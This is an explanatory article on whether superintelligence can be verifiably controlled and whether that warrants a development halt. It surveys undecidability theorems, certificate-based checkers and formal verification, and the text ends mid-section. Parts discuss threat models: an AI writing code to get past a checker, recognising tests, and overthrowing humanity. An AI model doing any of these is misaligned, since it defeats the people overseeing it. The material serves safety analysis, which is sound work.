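# Is there a verifiable way to keep superintelligence safe, and should the lack of one halt its development?

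## What is claimed, and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop them, arguing that nobody has a method for keeping such a system safe and under control. Critics respond that engineers solve problems by working on them, that campaigners overestimate the danger, or that a ban would do more harm than superintelligence would.

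Much of the disagreement turns on a few words that different people use differently.

### Superintelligence, control, alignment, verification

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades and now argues for a halt. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview, he conceded that superintelligence has no single standard definition. He defines it as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. He compares the gap to the one between a person and a mouse, which is much wider than the one between Einstein and everybody else. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it in more strategic terms, as a system that substantially surpasses humanity in economic, scientific, military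 and similar activities. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the introductory page of a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, defines it by power alone, as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation."

The choice of definition matters a little. Defining superintelligence as a system more powerful than every nation assumes part of the conclusion, because no nation could easily restrain such a system. A definition based on cognitive skill leaves open whether nations could restrain it.

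All of these definitions concern *general* systems, which can take on any task. A narrow system does one job, such as predicting how proteins fold, and may do it far better than any person without being a superintelligence. Much of the literature also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the whole range of human abilities, and some authors switch between AGI and superintelligence without clearly distinguishing the two.

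Control is people's ability to direct, correct or shut down a system, whatever its own aims. Alignment means that a system's own aims lead it to act as people intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, draws the same distinction. There, control concerns whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves, and alignment concerns whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. Saying that a system has aims does not imply that it has feelings. MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's fullest statement of its position, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does and needs no human-like desires to do so.

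It is possible to control an AI system that is not aligned with what people want, and vice versa. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the best-known defender of the view that control is impossible, gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under what Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, so the passenger has control but gets a result no passenger wants. Conversely, a superintelligence might do just what people would wish on reflection while nobody could stop it. Yampolskiy would not count that as a success, since he defines the "control problem" as how humanity can stay safely in charge *and* benefit from a superior intelligence. Other writers use the phrase for alignment, or for both control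 and alignment.

Verification means establishing, by proof or other checkable evidence, that a system has a stated property. It requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the property. Both are fairly easy for small programs. Yampolskiy gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, whose source code an engineer can check completely. A tool that books flights is harder, but its maker can still list what must never happen, such as a departure after the date by which the traveller has to arrive, and test for it. It is unclear what such a list would contain for a system that does new physics. Yampolskiy told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), that he did not think anyone could guarantee that what such a system invents would be harmless.

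So a system might be aligned, or under control, without anyone being able to know it. One of the four claims below is based on this possibility.

### Four claims in one sentence

"There is no way to keep superintelligence safe" can mean at least four things.

The most modest claim is that nobody has published a method, and one credible publication would refute it. ControlAI states it without qualification: "No method exists to contain or control such a system." Yampolskiy agrees with at least this much. He told Hagens that he knew of no patent or paper that even claims a mechanism for controlling superintelligence, and that all anyone has is "guardrails and blocks" on what current systems may discuss.

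MIRI makes a stronger claim, that nobody is close. Its researchers write that the field is "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence a lasting concern for worthwhile objectives, and that finding out how could take several generations of researchers. But they expect that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects they describe. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), also goes further than the statement on his organisation's website, writing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that there is "no technical solution in sight."

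Another claim is that no method can exist, and Yampolskiy holds it without qualification. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his 2024 book, he denies that the problem is a failure to find the right design among the possible ones: "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist." This claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working example would disprove it. Yudkowsky made that point against an earlier generation of sceptics, in a passage Yampolskiy himself quotes.

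Yampolskiy's favourite comparison for safe superintelligence is a perpetual motion machine. He used it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy* episode and again in September 2026, when he told Hagens that the companies are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", one that never makes a mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises, reconstructs the reasoning behind the comparison. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves and will encounter malevolent people. Guaranteeing their safety for good would therefore be like writing the most complex software ever without one bug and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. Formal verification, or mathematical proof about a program's behaviour,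 can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code where the verifier does not check. Yampolskiy explains his well-known estimate of the odds of extinction, above 99 percent, in the same way. He told Hagens that the figure expresses an impossibility, just as "zero" would express anyone's odds of building a perpetual motion machine.

The last claim is that a safe system might exist but nobody could verify that it was safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defends a version of this claim, drawing on theorems about questions that no algorithm can answer in every case. It argues that an engineer may be able to check one fixed system at one moment, but no algorithm can extend that certificate to whatever the system becomes after modifying itself. Lasting certification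 is therefore possible only for systems that have stopped changing in any way that affects their behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita credits Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017. MIRI has a similar but more practical worry, that a theory of how a superintelligence will behave once it has a real chance to take over can be tested only once, and that an error in the theory would mean extinction.

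These claims are easily confused, sometimes within a single text. Yampolskiy's 2022 paper opens by complaining that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable, which is different from lacking a method. A few paragraphs later he concludes that it is not solvable, and soon after that he writes that its status is not known "with any degree of confidence." Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* cites the same paper to support the sentence "We now know there is no solution."

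Writers also differ on what counts as "safe". Yampolskiy grants that research can make AI safer, but where extinction is possible he accepts nothing short of complete safety. Yudkowsky would accept any strategy that gives a significant chance that some people survive, and he thinks even this is too difficult at present. He therefore claims less than Yampolskiy about what is impossible in principle, but his view is bleaker in another respect, because he expects researchers to miss a much lower standard.

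### A conditional halt and a permanent one

A halt is a stop to building superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for a conditional halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. AI scientists, politicians and tens of thousands of others have signed it. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold: there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supports building it.

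The signatories claim only that scientific consensus is lacking now, and take no position on whether a method is possible. That consensus could in principle form without a proof. Even if a method convinced every scientist, the prohibition would remain if the public did not want the technology. Stuart Russell, a signatory and the co-author of a widely used AI textbook, denies that this is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Others read it more strongly, including Des Browne, a former British defence secretary and fellow signatory, who argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* for preventing superintelligence outright.

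MIRI takes a position close to the Statement's, that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity. Its staff have drafted a treaty to that end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt the advance of dangerous capabilities while people keep access to current, safe applications.

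"A pause is not enough," Yampolskiy told Hagens. "It has to be a permanent ban." The ban would cover only general superintelligence. Developers would stop training systems on all available data to make them as capable as possible. Instead, they would pick a specific problem, such as protein folding, and train a model for a human to use on that problem alone. He thinks this would bring the economic and scientific benefits without "a replacement for humanity." He has become more demanding since the announcement of his 2024 book, in which he suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans and called for more money for safety research.

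The practical difference between the two demands depends on which of the four claims is true. If no safe design can exist, scientists who judge correctly will never reach the consensus that the Statement requires, and its conditional prohibition will last as long as Yampolskiy's ban. If a safe method is possible but far off, only the Statement's prohibition could later be lifted.

### The argument in steps

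Few advocates of a halt set out their reasoning formally, but most of them rely on something like the following.

1. *Nobody knows a method for keeping a superintelligence safe and under control.* The main reply is that an unsolved problem can still be a solvable one, which is the view of Jan Leike, a former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him.

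2. *A long search for one has failed.* Against this, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, has it that far fewer people were searching than outsiders supposed.

3. *A failure would be irreversible.* A reviewer for Lawfare answers that it remains an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

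4. *The builder must show that the system is safe before building it.* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence and class it with electricity and the internet, which, if they are right, removes the reason for a special burden of proof.

5. *Therefore nobody should build it.* Opponents of a halt reply that stopping has costs of its own, among them the loss of benefits that even Bourgon expects from a superintelligence people could steer.

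The fourth premise matters more than its place in the list suggests. A burden of proof determines who loses when neither side can establish its claim, and without one the first premise supports only the conclusion that nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe. Browne's example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne complains that nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence. The rule also creates a problem when combined with the claim about verification. If the builder has to show safety and nobody can ever show it, the halt is permanent even if a perfectly safe design exists.

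Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Theorems about the limits of algorithms and attempts to design systems that come with a proof of their safety bear on the two strongest readings of the first premise, that no method can exist and that nobody could verify one. They don't show how close researchers are to having such a method. The evidence for that comes from the methods researchers have proposed, and from experiments and incidents with existing AI systems, which show how such methods perform on something weaker than a superintelligence. Expert opinion is indirect evidence of how close researchers are, but it bears directly on the Statement, because the Statement's first condition concerns what scientists believe.

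History provides part of the evidence for what a failed search shows. Yudkowsky cites heavier-than-air flight, nuclear energy and the journey to the Moon as feats that it would have been rash to declare impossible. The obvious counterexample is Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine, which really is impossible. Safety rules in other fields are relevant to who should carry the burden of proof. Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test, because no superintelligence has yet failed and accidents with weaker systems are only a partial guide. Even someone who accepts all four premises still has to weigh the risk of building superintelligence against the losses from a halt, and consider whether governments could enforce one.

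## Theorems that rule out a general safety test

People who claim that no safe design can exist, or that nobody could verify one, usually appeal to theorems about the limits of algorithms. The oldest dates from the 1930s, and most of the recent papers on AI adapt its proof. The classical theorems are beyond dispute, but their implications for a particular system are much less clear.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

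A program that adds two numbers finishes, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. It is undecidable, which means no single algorithm can answer correctly for every program and every input.

Alan Turing's proof works by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm D could always correctly determine whether a program stops or runs forever on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, G, which takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If D outputs "stops", G goes into an endless loop, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is run on its own code, D's output is about G itself, and G does the opposite. D is therefore wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

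Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can identify every program that never stops. If one existed, a programmer could run it alongside the program being tested and wait for one of them to finish. That would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. Most of the results below come from this asymmetry.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to everything else a program might do. Take any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering every question politely. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard proof. A program that never answers anything lacks the property in this example, and some program Q has it. Given any program X and input w, build a combined program that first runs X on w, throws the result away,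 and then behaves exactly like Q. If X stops, the combined program behaves like Q and has the property. If X runs forever, the combined program never answers and lacks it. An algorithm that could detect the property would therefore reveal whether X stops. (For a property that the silent program has, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.)

The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

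### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned this reasoning into an argument about AI. They assume that someone has written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable strategy for keeping humans from harm. Containment then needs a harm test, which takes a program and its input (for a superintelligence, the state of the world) and determines whether running the program would harm humans. It also needs a controller that blocks the program if so and runs it otherwise. The controller is trivial once the harm test exists, so the proof concerns the test.

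1. Take any computation T with any input I.
2. Write a program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, and then carries out an explicitly harmful procedure.
3. Because T runs in isolation, it cannot harm anyone itself. The program harms humans if it reaches the harmful procedure, and it reaches it exactly when T stops.
4. A harm test applied to this program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
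5. T and I were arbitrary, so a harm test that worked for every program would solve the halting problem. No such test exists.

The proof is correct, but it is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computation and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. This step is weaker than the theorem. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, can carry out any computation. If it runs those programs in isolation and never uses the harmful operation, it is harmless in the sense of the proof, and a programmer can see that from its code. The theorem needs a program that really would run the arbitrary computation and then do harm, not just one that can simulate any computation.

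Alfonseca and colleagues also state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property of a program and not only its behaviour. They consider avoiding the problem by allowing only restricted kinds of programs that mathematicians know how to verify, as engineers already do for tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and the whole world as its input. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that their theorem does not support.

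### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a smaller and more practical case in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, posted in November. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper who can read the code must decide whether each one may run. The rules are fixed and precise. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A certificate that a program breaks a rule might be the number of steps after which it does so, which the gatekeeper checks by running the program for that many steps.

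If the rule is "never perform the forbidden operation", every violation has a certificate of this kind, but no system of certificates covers every compliant program and no others. A program that has behaved for a thousand steps may misbehave at the next one. For two other rules, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and responsiveness requires it to eventually answer every request. In the case of responsiveness, a program that answers today's request may fail on tomorrow's, and a program that has not answered yet may only be slow.

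Pérez-Acle proves that the gatekeeper can confirm a fact about visible behaviour in all cases only if some finite record settles it permanently. This can help people who write rules. A program can visibly and irrevocably meet a requirement such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting", but it can't meet a "never" or "always eventually" requirement in this way.

The clearest example involves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle's program goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe (the forbidden operation) only if it finds a number that is not such a sum. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but no one has proved the conjecture. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of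 Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, still treats it as unproven. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. A control program built on a false claim, that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

The Goldbach program can be certified safe only if the conjecture has a proof, and that proof would be the certificate. Nobody yet knows whether this short, readable program is safe, but the theorems do not imply that nobody ever will.

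Call a rulebook sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not certify and that is only a constant number of bits longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and perform the operation, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore contains no certificate for it, the search never ends, and the program never does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple certifiers, between 64 and 409 characters long, adding less than 950 characters of code in each case. None of the certifiers approved its program, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

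A time limit removes the undecidability, because a checker can find out whether a program performs the forbidden operation within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps. But no checker can always do this faster by reading the code. Somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough for the program to do this within the limit, the answer is wrong. So a checker that is right about every program must spend nearly *T* steps, up to a constant factor, on some of them. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written this way, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden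 operation.

The same argument explains why the finiteness of real computers helps so little. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, so it must eventually repeat one, and a checker can wait for that. But for some programs the wait is on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, which is more than any real computer could run.

These awkward programs are all contrived. To see how often ordinary ones cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle classified a program as safe or unsafe only on conclusive evidence, such as its stopping or returning to an earlier state, and left the rest out of the error counts. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe. Each test ran a program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden happened.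 Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Over all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Confidentiality was the exception, because the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of compliant programs however long it ran. All the wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined, at limits of 1,024 and 4,096 steps, publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output always looks longer than the other.

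The simulation shows that the obstruction is rare among random strings of instructions, but it may be more common in code written by an AI system, especially if the system knows how the checker works and is trying to get past it. That last case is the worrying one for superintelligence. How much such a system could gain by writing programs that are hard to check depends on what the checker does when it can't reach a verdict.

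### All programs and this program

The theorems rule out a single procedure that can judge the safety of every possible program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A developer needs a proof about only one program and can choose which program to write. Many programs are easy to prove safe. For instance, a program that contains no forbidden operation and no means of calling one will never perform one. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions on a smaller machine. Methods that gave a verdict only on conclusive evidence settled the safety of 98.2 percent of them without error.

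More exactly, the theorems rule out a checker that is always right *and* always gives an answer. A checker that may refuse can still be sound. Consider again the program that searches for its own certificate. A sound checker does not certify it, the gatekeeper turns it away, and the only loss is a safe program that nobody needed. An AI system that writes code against a sound checker can cause any number of such refusals, but it cannot get an unsafe program approved, however clever it is. (It might attack the checker in other ways, or exploit an error in the rules, but these are different problems from undecidability.)

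In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Any other program can be on the list or off it. The Linux operating system already has a gatekeeper of this kind, which admits only those extensions to its core that it can prove safe. Such a gatekeeper also keeps out some good programs, and may keep out many. In an exercise with small finite models, the crudest safe list, which admits only models that contain no forbidden operation, let in 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Admitting only safe programs would be little comfort if every useful superintelligent system were kept out, but none of the theorems establishes that this would happen.

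Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn the same distinction into a proposal. They accept that nobody can test an *arbitrary* AI system for alignment. They therefore argue that developers should build systems from a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it, rather than build arbitrary systems and test them afterwards. Developers could combine these models and operations into infinitely many systems, all guaranteed to have the property.

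Their proposal also requires that the system always halts. It relies on a judge function, a program that marks each output as acceptable or not, which can't work if the output never arrives. An ordinary neural network does halt, since it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is *L* bits long, an engineer could in principle check all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. This is infeasible in practice, so Melo and colleagues suggest using the judge function as a filter. It inspects each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with an acceptable stock answer. Halting is no longer guaranteed if the network runs in a loop so that it acts repeatedly, as AI agents do. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a device such as a step counter that forces the agent to stop.

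Melo and colleagues concede that halting only makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned and does not make it aligned. Most of the difficulty then lies in writing the judge function, which has to express what people want in a form that a computer can evaluate. They assume this function already exists. A judge that approves outputs one at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many of them. They therefore have a good answer to the theorems, but not a method for controlling a superintelligence.

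### What people can prove and a trusted system cannot

The rulebook cannot certify the program that searches for its own certificate, yet anyone who knows the rulebook is sound can see that the program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, base a theorem about AI on this gap between a system and the people who rely on it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task that a human can provably solve.

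In the simplest version, the AI system's task is to say whether a program always stops. Somebody can write a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the system answers "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. People who trust the system can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but the system itself can never give that answer. Training a new system to recognise the program does not help, since somebody can write another program that calls the new system.

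Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for other questions, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also prove a version in which the system may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, assuming that the system itself always finishes. Even then, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 percent and on which the system always has to abstain.

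The theorem sounds dramatic largely because its definition of human-level reasoning disqualifies a system that misses even one puzzle. A machine could outperform every scientist alive and still fail the definition because of a program written specifically to call it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances." The theorem does count against the hope of building a flawless AI verifier and leaving every question of safety to it. But where the verifier falls short it abstains, as a cautious verifier should. People can also still prove things about a particular AI system, and if anything the theorem gives them an advantage, though only as long as their trust in the system is justified.

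### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety certificate for one version of a program may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that takes a program's code and produces the code of its successor. If the successor's behaviour depends only on what the original program does, and not on how it is written, then having a successor with the same safety status is itself a property of the program's behaviour. If the rule also preserves the safety status of some programs and changes that of others, Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the status is preserved.

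As stated, the theorem assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. This assumption fits a requirement such as "always answer", but not "never open the safe", which a program can meet by never answering. The restriction is minor because the same argument works without the assumption.

A more serious problem is that Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers that no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program *already certified as safe* will be safe. The theorem covers all programs, and the certified ones could be an easy special case. They are in the paper's own illustration, where a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rule of change deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The successor is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. Some other rules do make the question undecidable even for certified programs. One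 such rule requires the successor to first finish running whatever program the current version prints.

Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. If a program prints 1, its successor prints 2, the next prints 3, and so on, the behaviour never stops changing, but every version will clearly give an answer, even if the same rule of change would break some other program. Still, a developer who lets a system rewrite itself without restriction has no general method for telling in advance whether the next version will be safe.

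Gumbau Mezquita also relies on this in answering Melo and colleagues, while granting that an exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system. But a guarantee for a system that modifies itself must cover whatever finite configuration comes next, and therefore, the argument goes, all of them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, rules that out, because no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Exhaustive search may be hopeless even for a single finite system. Chess, for example, has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, so a perfect analysis exists in principle, but no computer could ever check them all.

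The point about exhaustive search is fair, and Melo and colleagues make it themselves. The appeal to Trakhtenbrot misses their proposal, which is to certify only the machines they build, not every finite machine. If a system may change itself only by operations that provably preserve the property, each version has the same guarantee as the one before. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about self-modification need not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that the system would then lose some of its capacity to improve. The two sides disagree less about mathematics than about whether a system built under such restrictions could still be a superintelligence. Undecidability does not answer that question, which belongs to the research programmes that try to design AI with a proof of safety.

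### Checking the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) makes an older argument that would apply even if every question were decidable. A proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. The checker may be faulty, so it needs a checker of its own, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that the proof is correct, but never to 100 percent. Yampolskiy concludes that AI, and superintelligence even more so, is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe."

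Gumbau Mezquita applies the regress to plans to have one AI system supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, and a supervisor strong enough to have no blind spots is itself a general AI that needs a supervisor.

The regress is real, but it applies to every proof, including those of the theorems in this section. Yampolskiy accepts this. Most of his paper is about mathematics, and he ends by saying that his own argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is." People still rely on arithmetic even though its proofs have fallible checkers. If they should demand more of superintelligence, the reason has to be that a mistake would do more harm, since the regress is no worse in that case.

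Adding independent checkers reduces some errors, but not errors in the specification, which is the statement to be proved. Karazoupis demonstrated this with Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical proofs, by submitting a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A small change in the arithmetic meant that the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because it did establish the statement submitted. That statement was not Goldbach's conjecture, and a seventh check of the same kind would not have caught the error. A proof that a superintelligence is "safe" would carry the same risk, and safety is much harder to state than Goldbach's conjecture.

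If certainty is unattainable, developers might settle for a high probability. Yampolskiy himself writes that probabilistic verification could give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for." Pérez-Acle proves that even a checker that makes random choices cannot be right with a probability of at least two thirds on *every* program. If such a checker existed, one could calculate, step by step, how probable each of its two answers is and choose the first to pass one half. That procedure would be an ordinary algorithm of the kind that cannot exist. But this result is again about every program, and it doesn't limit how accurate a checker can be on the programs it is likely to be given.

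To show the limits of statistical testing, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions of a system, each of which passes every test so far and fails on the next input. The scores stay perfect however long testing continues, but no version is safe. Nobody would expect this to happen by accident, as Gumbau Mezquita agrees. If testers draw their tests at random from the situations the system will face, and the system cannot tell a test from the real thing, then after 3,000 tests without a failure they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Both conditions are doubtful for a superintelligence, which would face situations that nobody has sampled and might well recognise a test. And a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high if one failure could be fatal. These are strong reasons to distrust testing, but they come from facts about AI systems and the world,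 not from the theorems.

Disaster can remain unlikely even if the risk never reaches zero. If the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year, one becomes almost certain over the centuries, but if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. Yampolskiy, who demands complete safety, would reject even the 2 percent. One can accept or reject his view of how much risk is tolerable without disputing any of the theorems.

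## Systems designed so that safety can be proved

Despite Rice's theorem, a developer can choose a program that comes with a proof. Engineers have used formal verification to write such programs for decades, and several AI researchers have proposed making advanced AI safe in the same way. The technique works well for some kinds of safety, but it is doubtful whether it can prove the kind that matters for superintelligence.

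### Specification, model and proof

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever name arrives over the network. If the name is 40 bytes long and the program doesn't check the length, the last 24 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers have long used it to take over computers.

To prove that the program never does this, an engineer needs a specification, which here requires that for every input, each byte the program copies lands in one of the 16 reserved places. The engineer also needs a model that describes in formal logic what each instruction does to the machine's memory. The proof then derives the specification from the model and the program's code. If the program compares the length of the name, *n*, with 16 and stops when *n* is larger, copying starts only if *n* ≤ 16. It fills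 places 0 to *n* − 1, so it never goes beyond place 15. The proof covers every possible name, whereas a tester could only try them one at a time.

Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and finding one may take years. Checking one is much easier, because a small program can confirm that every step follows one of a few fixed rules. People can therefore rely on a proof written by an AI system they don't trust. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again.

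The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. Its developers proved that its C code does what its specification describes, so, as the seL4 project notes, the kernel is free of buffer overflows and several other common errors. Other proofs show that applications running on the kernel cannot alter or learn information without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the last of these proofs for 64-bit ARM processors in August. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme she directs, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by a friendly team of hackers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

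seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The developers assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that no other device in the computer overwrites the kernel's memory. They leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, not others the developers know about, such as the time an operation takes. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, and add that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world."

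The assumptions behind a proof sometimes fail. *Who Watches the Watchers*, from kirancodes.me, describes a compression program that ten AI agents built and proved correct in the language Lean. The proof did not cover the runtime, the underlying software the program needed to run, and the runtime contained a buffer overflow.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 for each line of code. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

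AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem had the model Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs.

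EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs model a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that they therefore don't rule out errors that arise when several threads run at once or when the hardware misbehaves. They also don't show that a library produces the right output. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank image would pass unless the test contained an assertion about the image.

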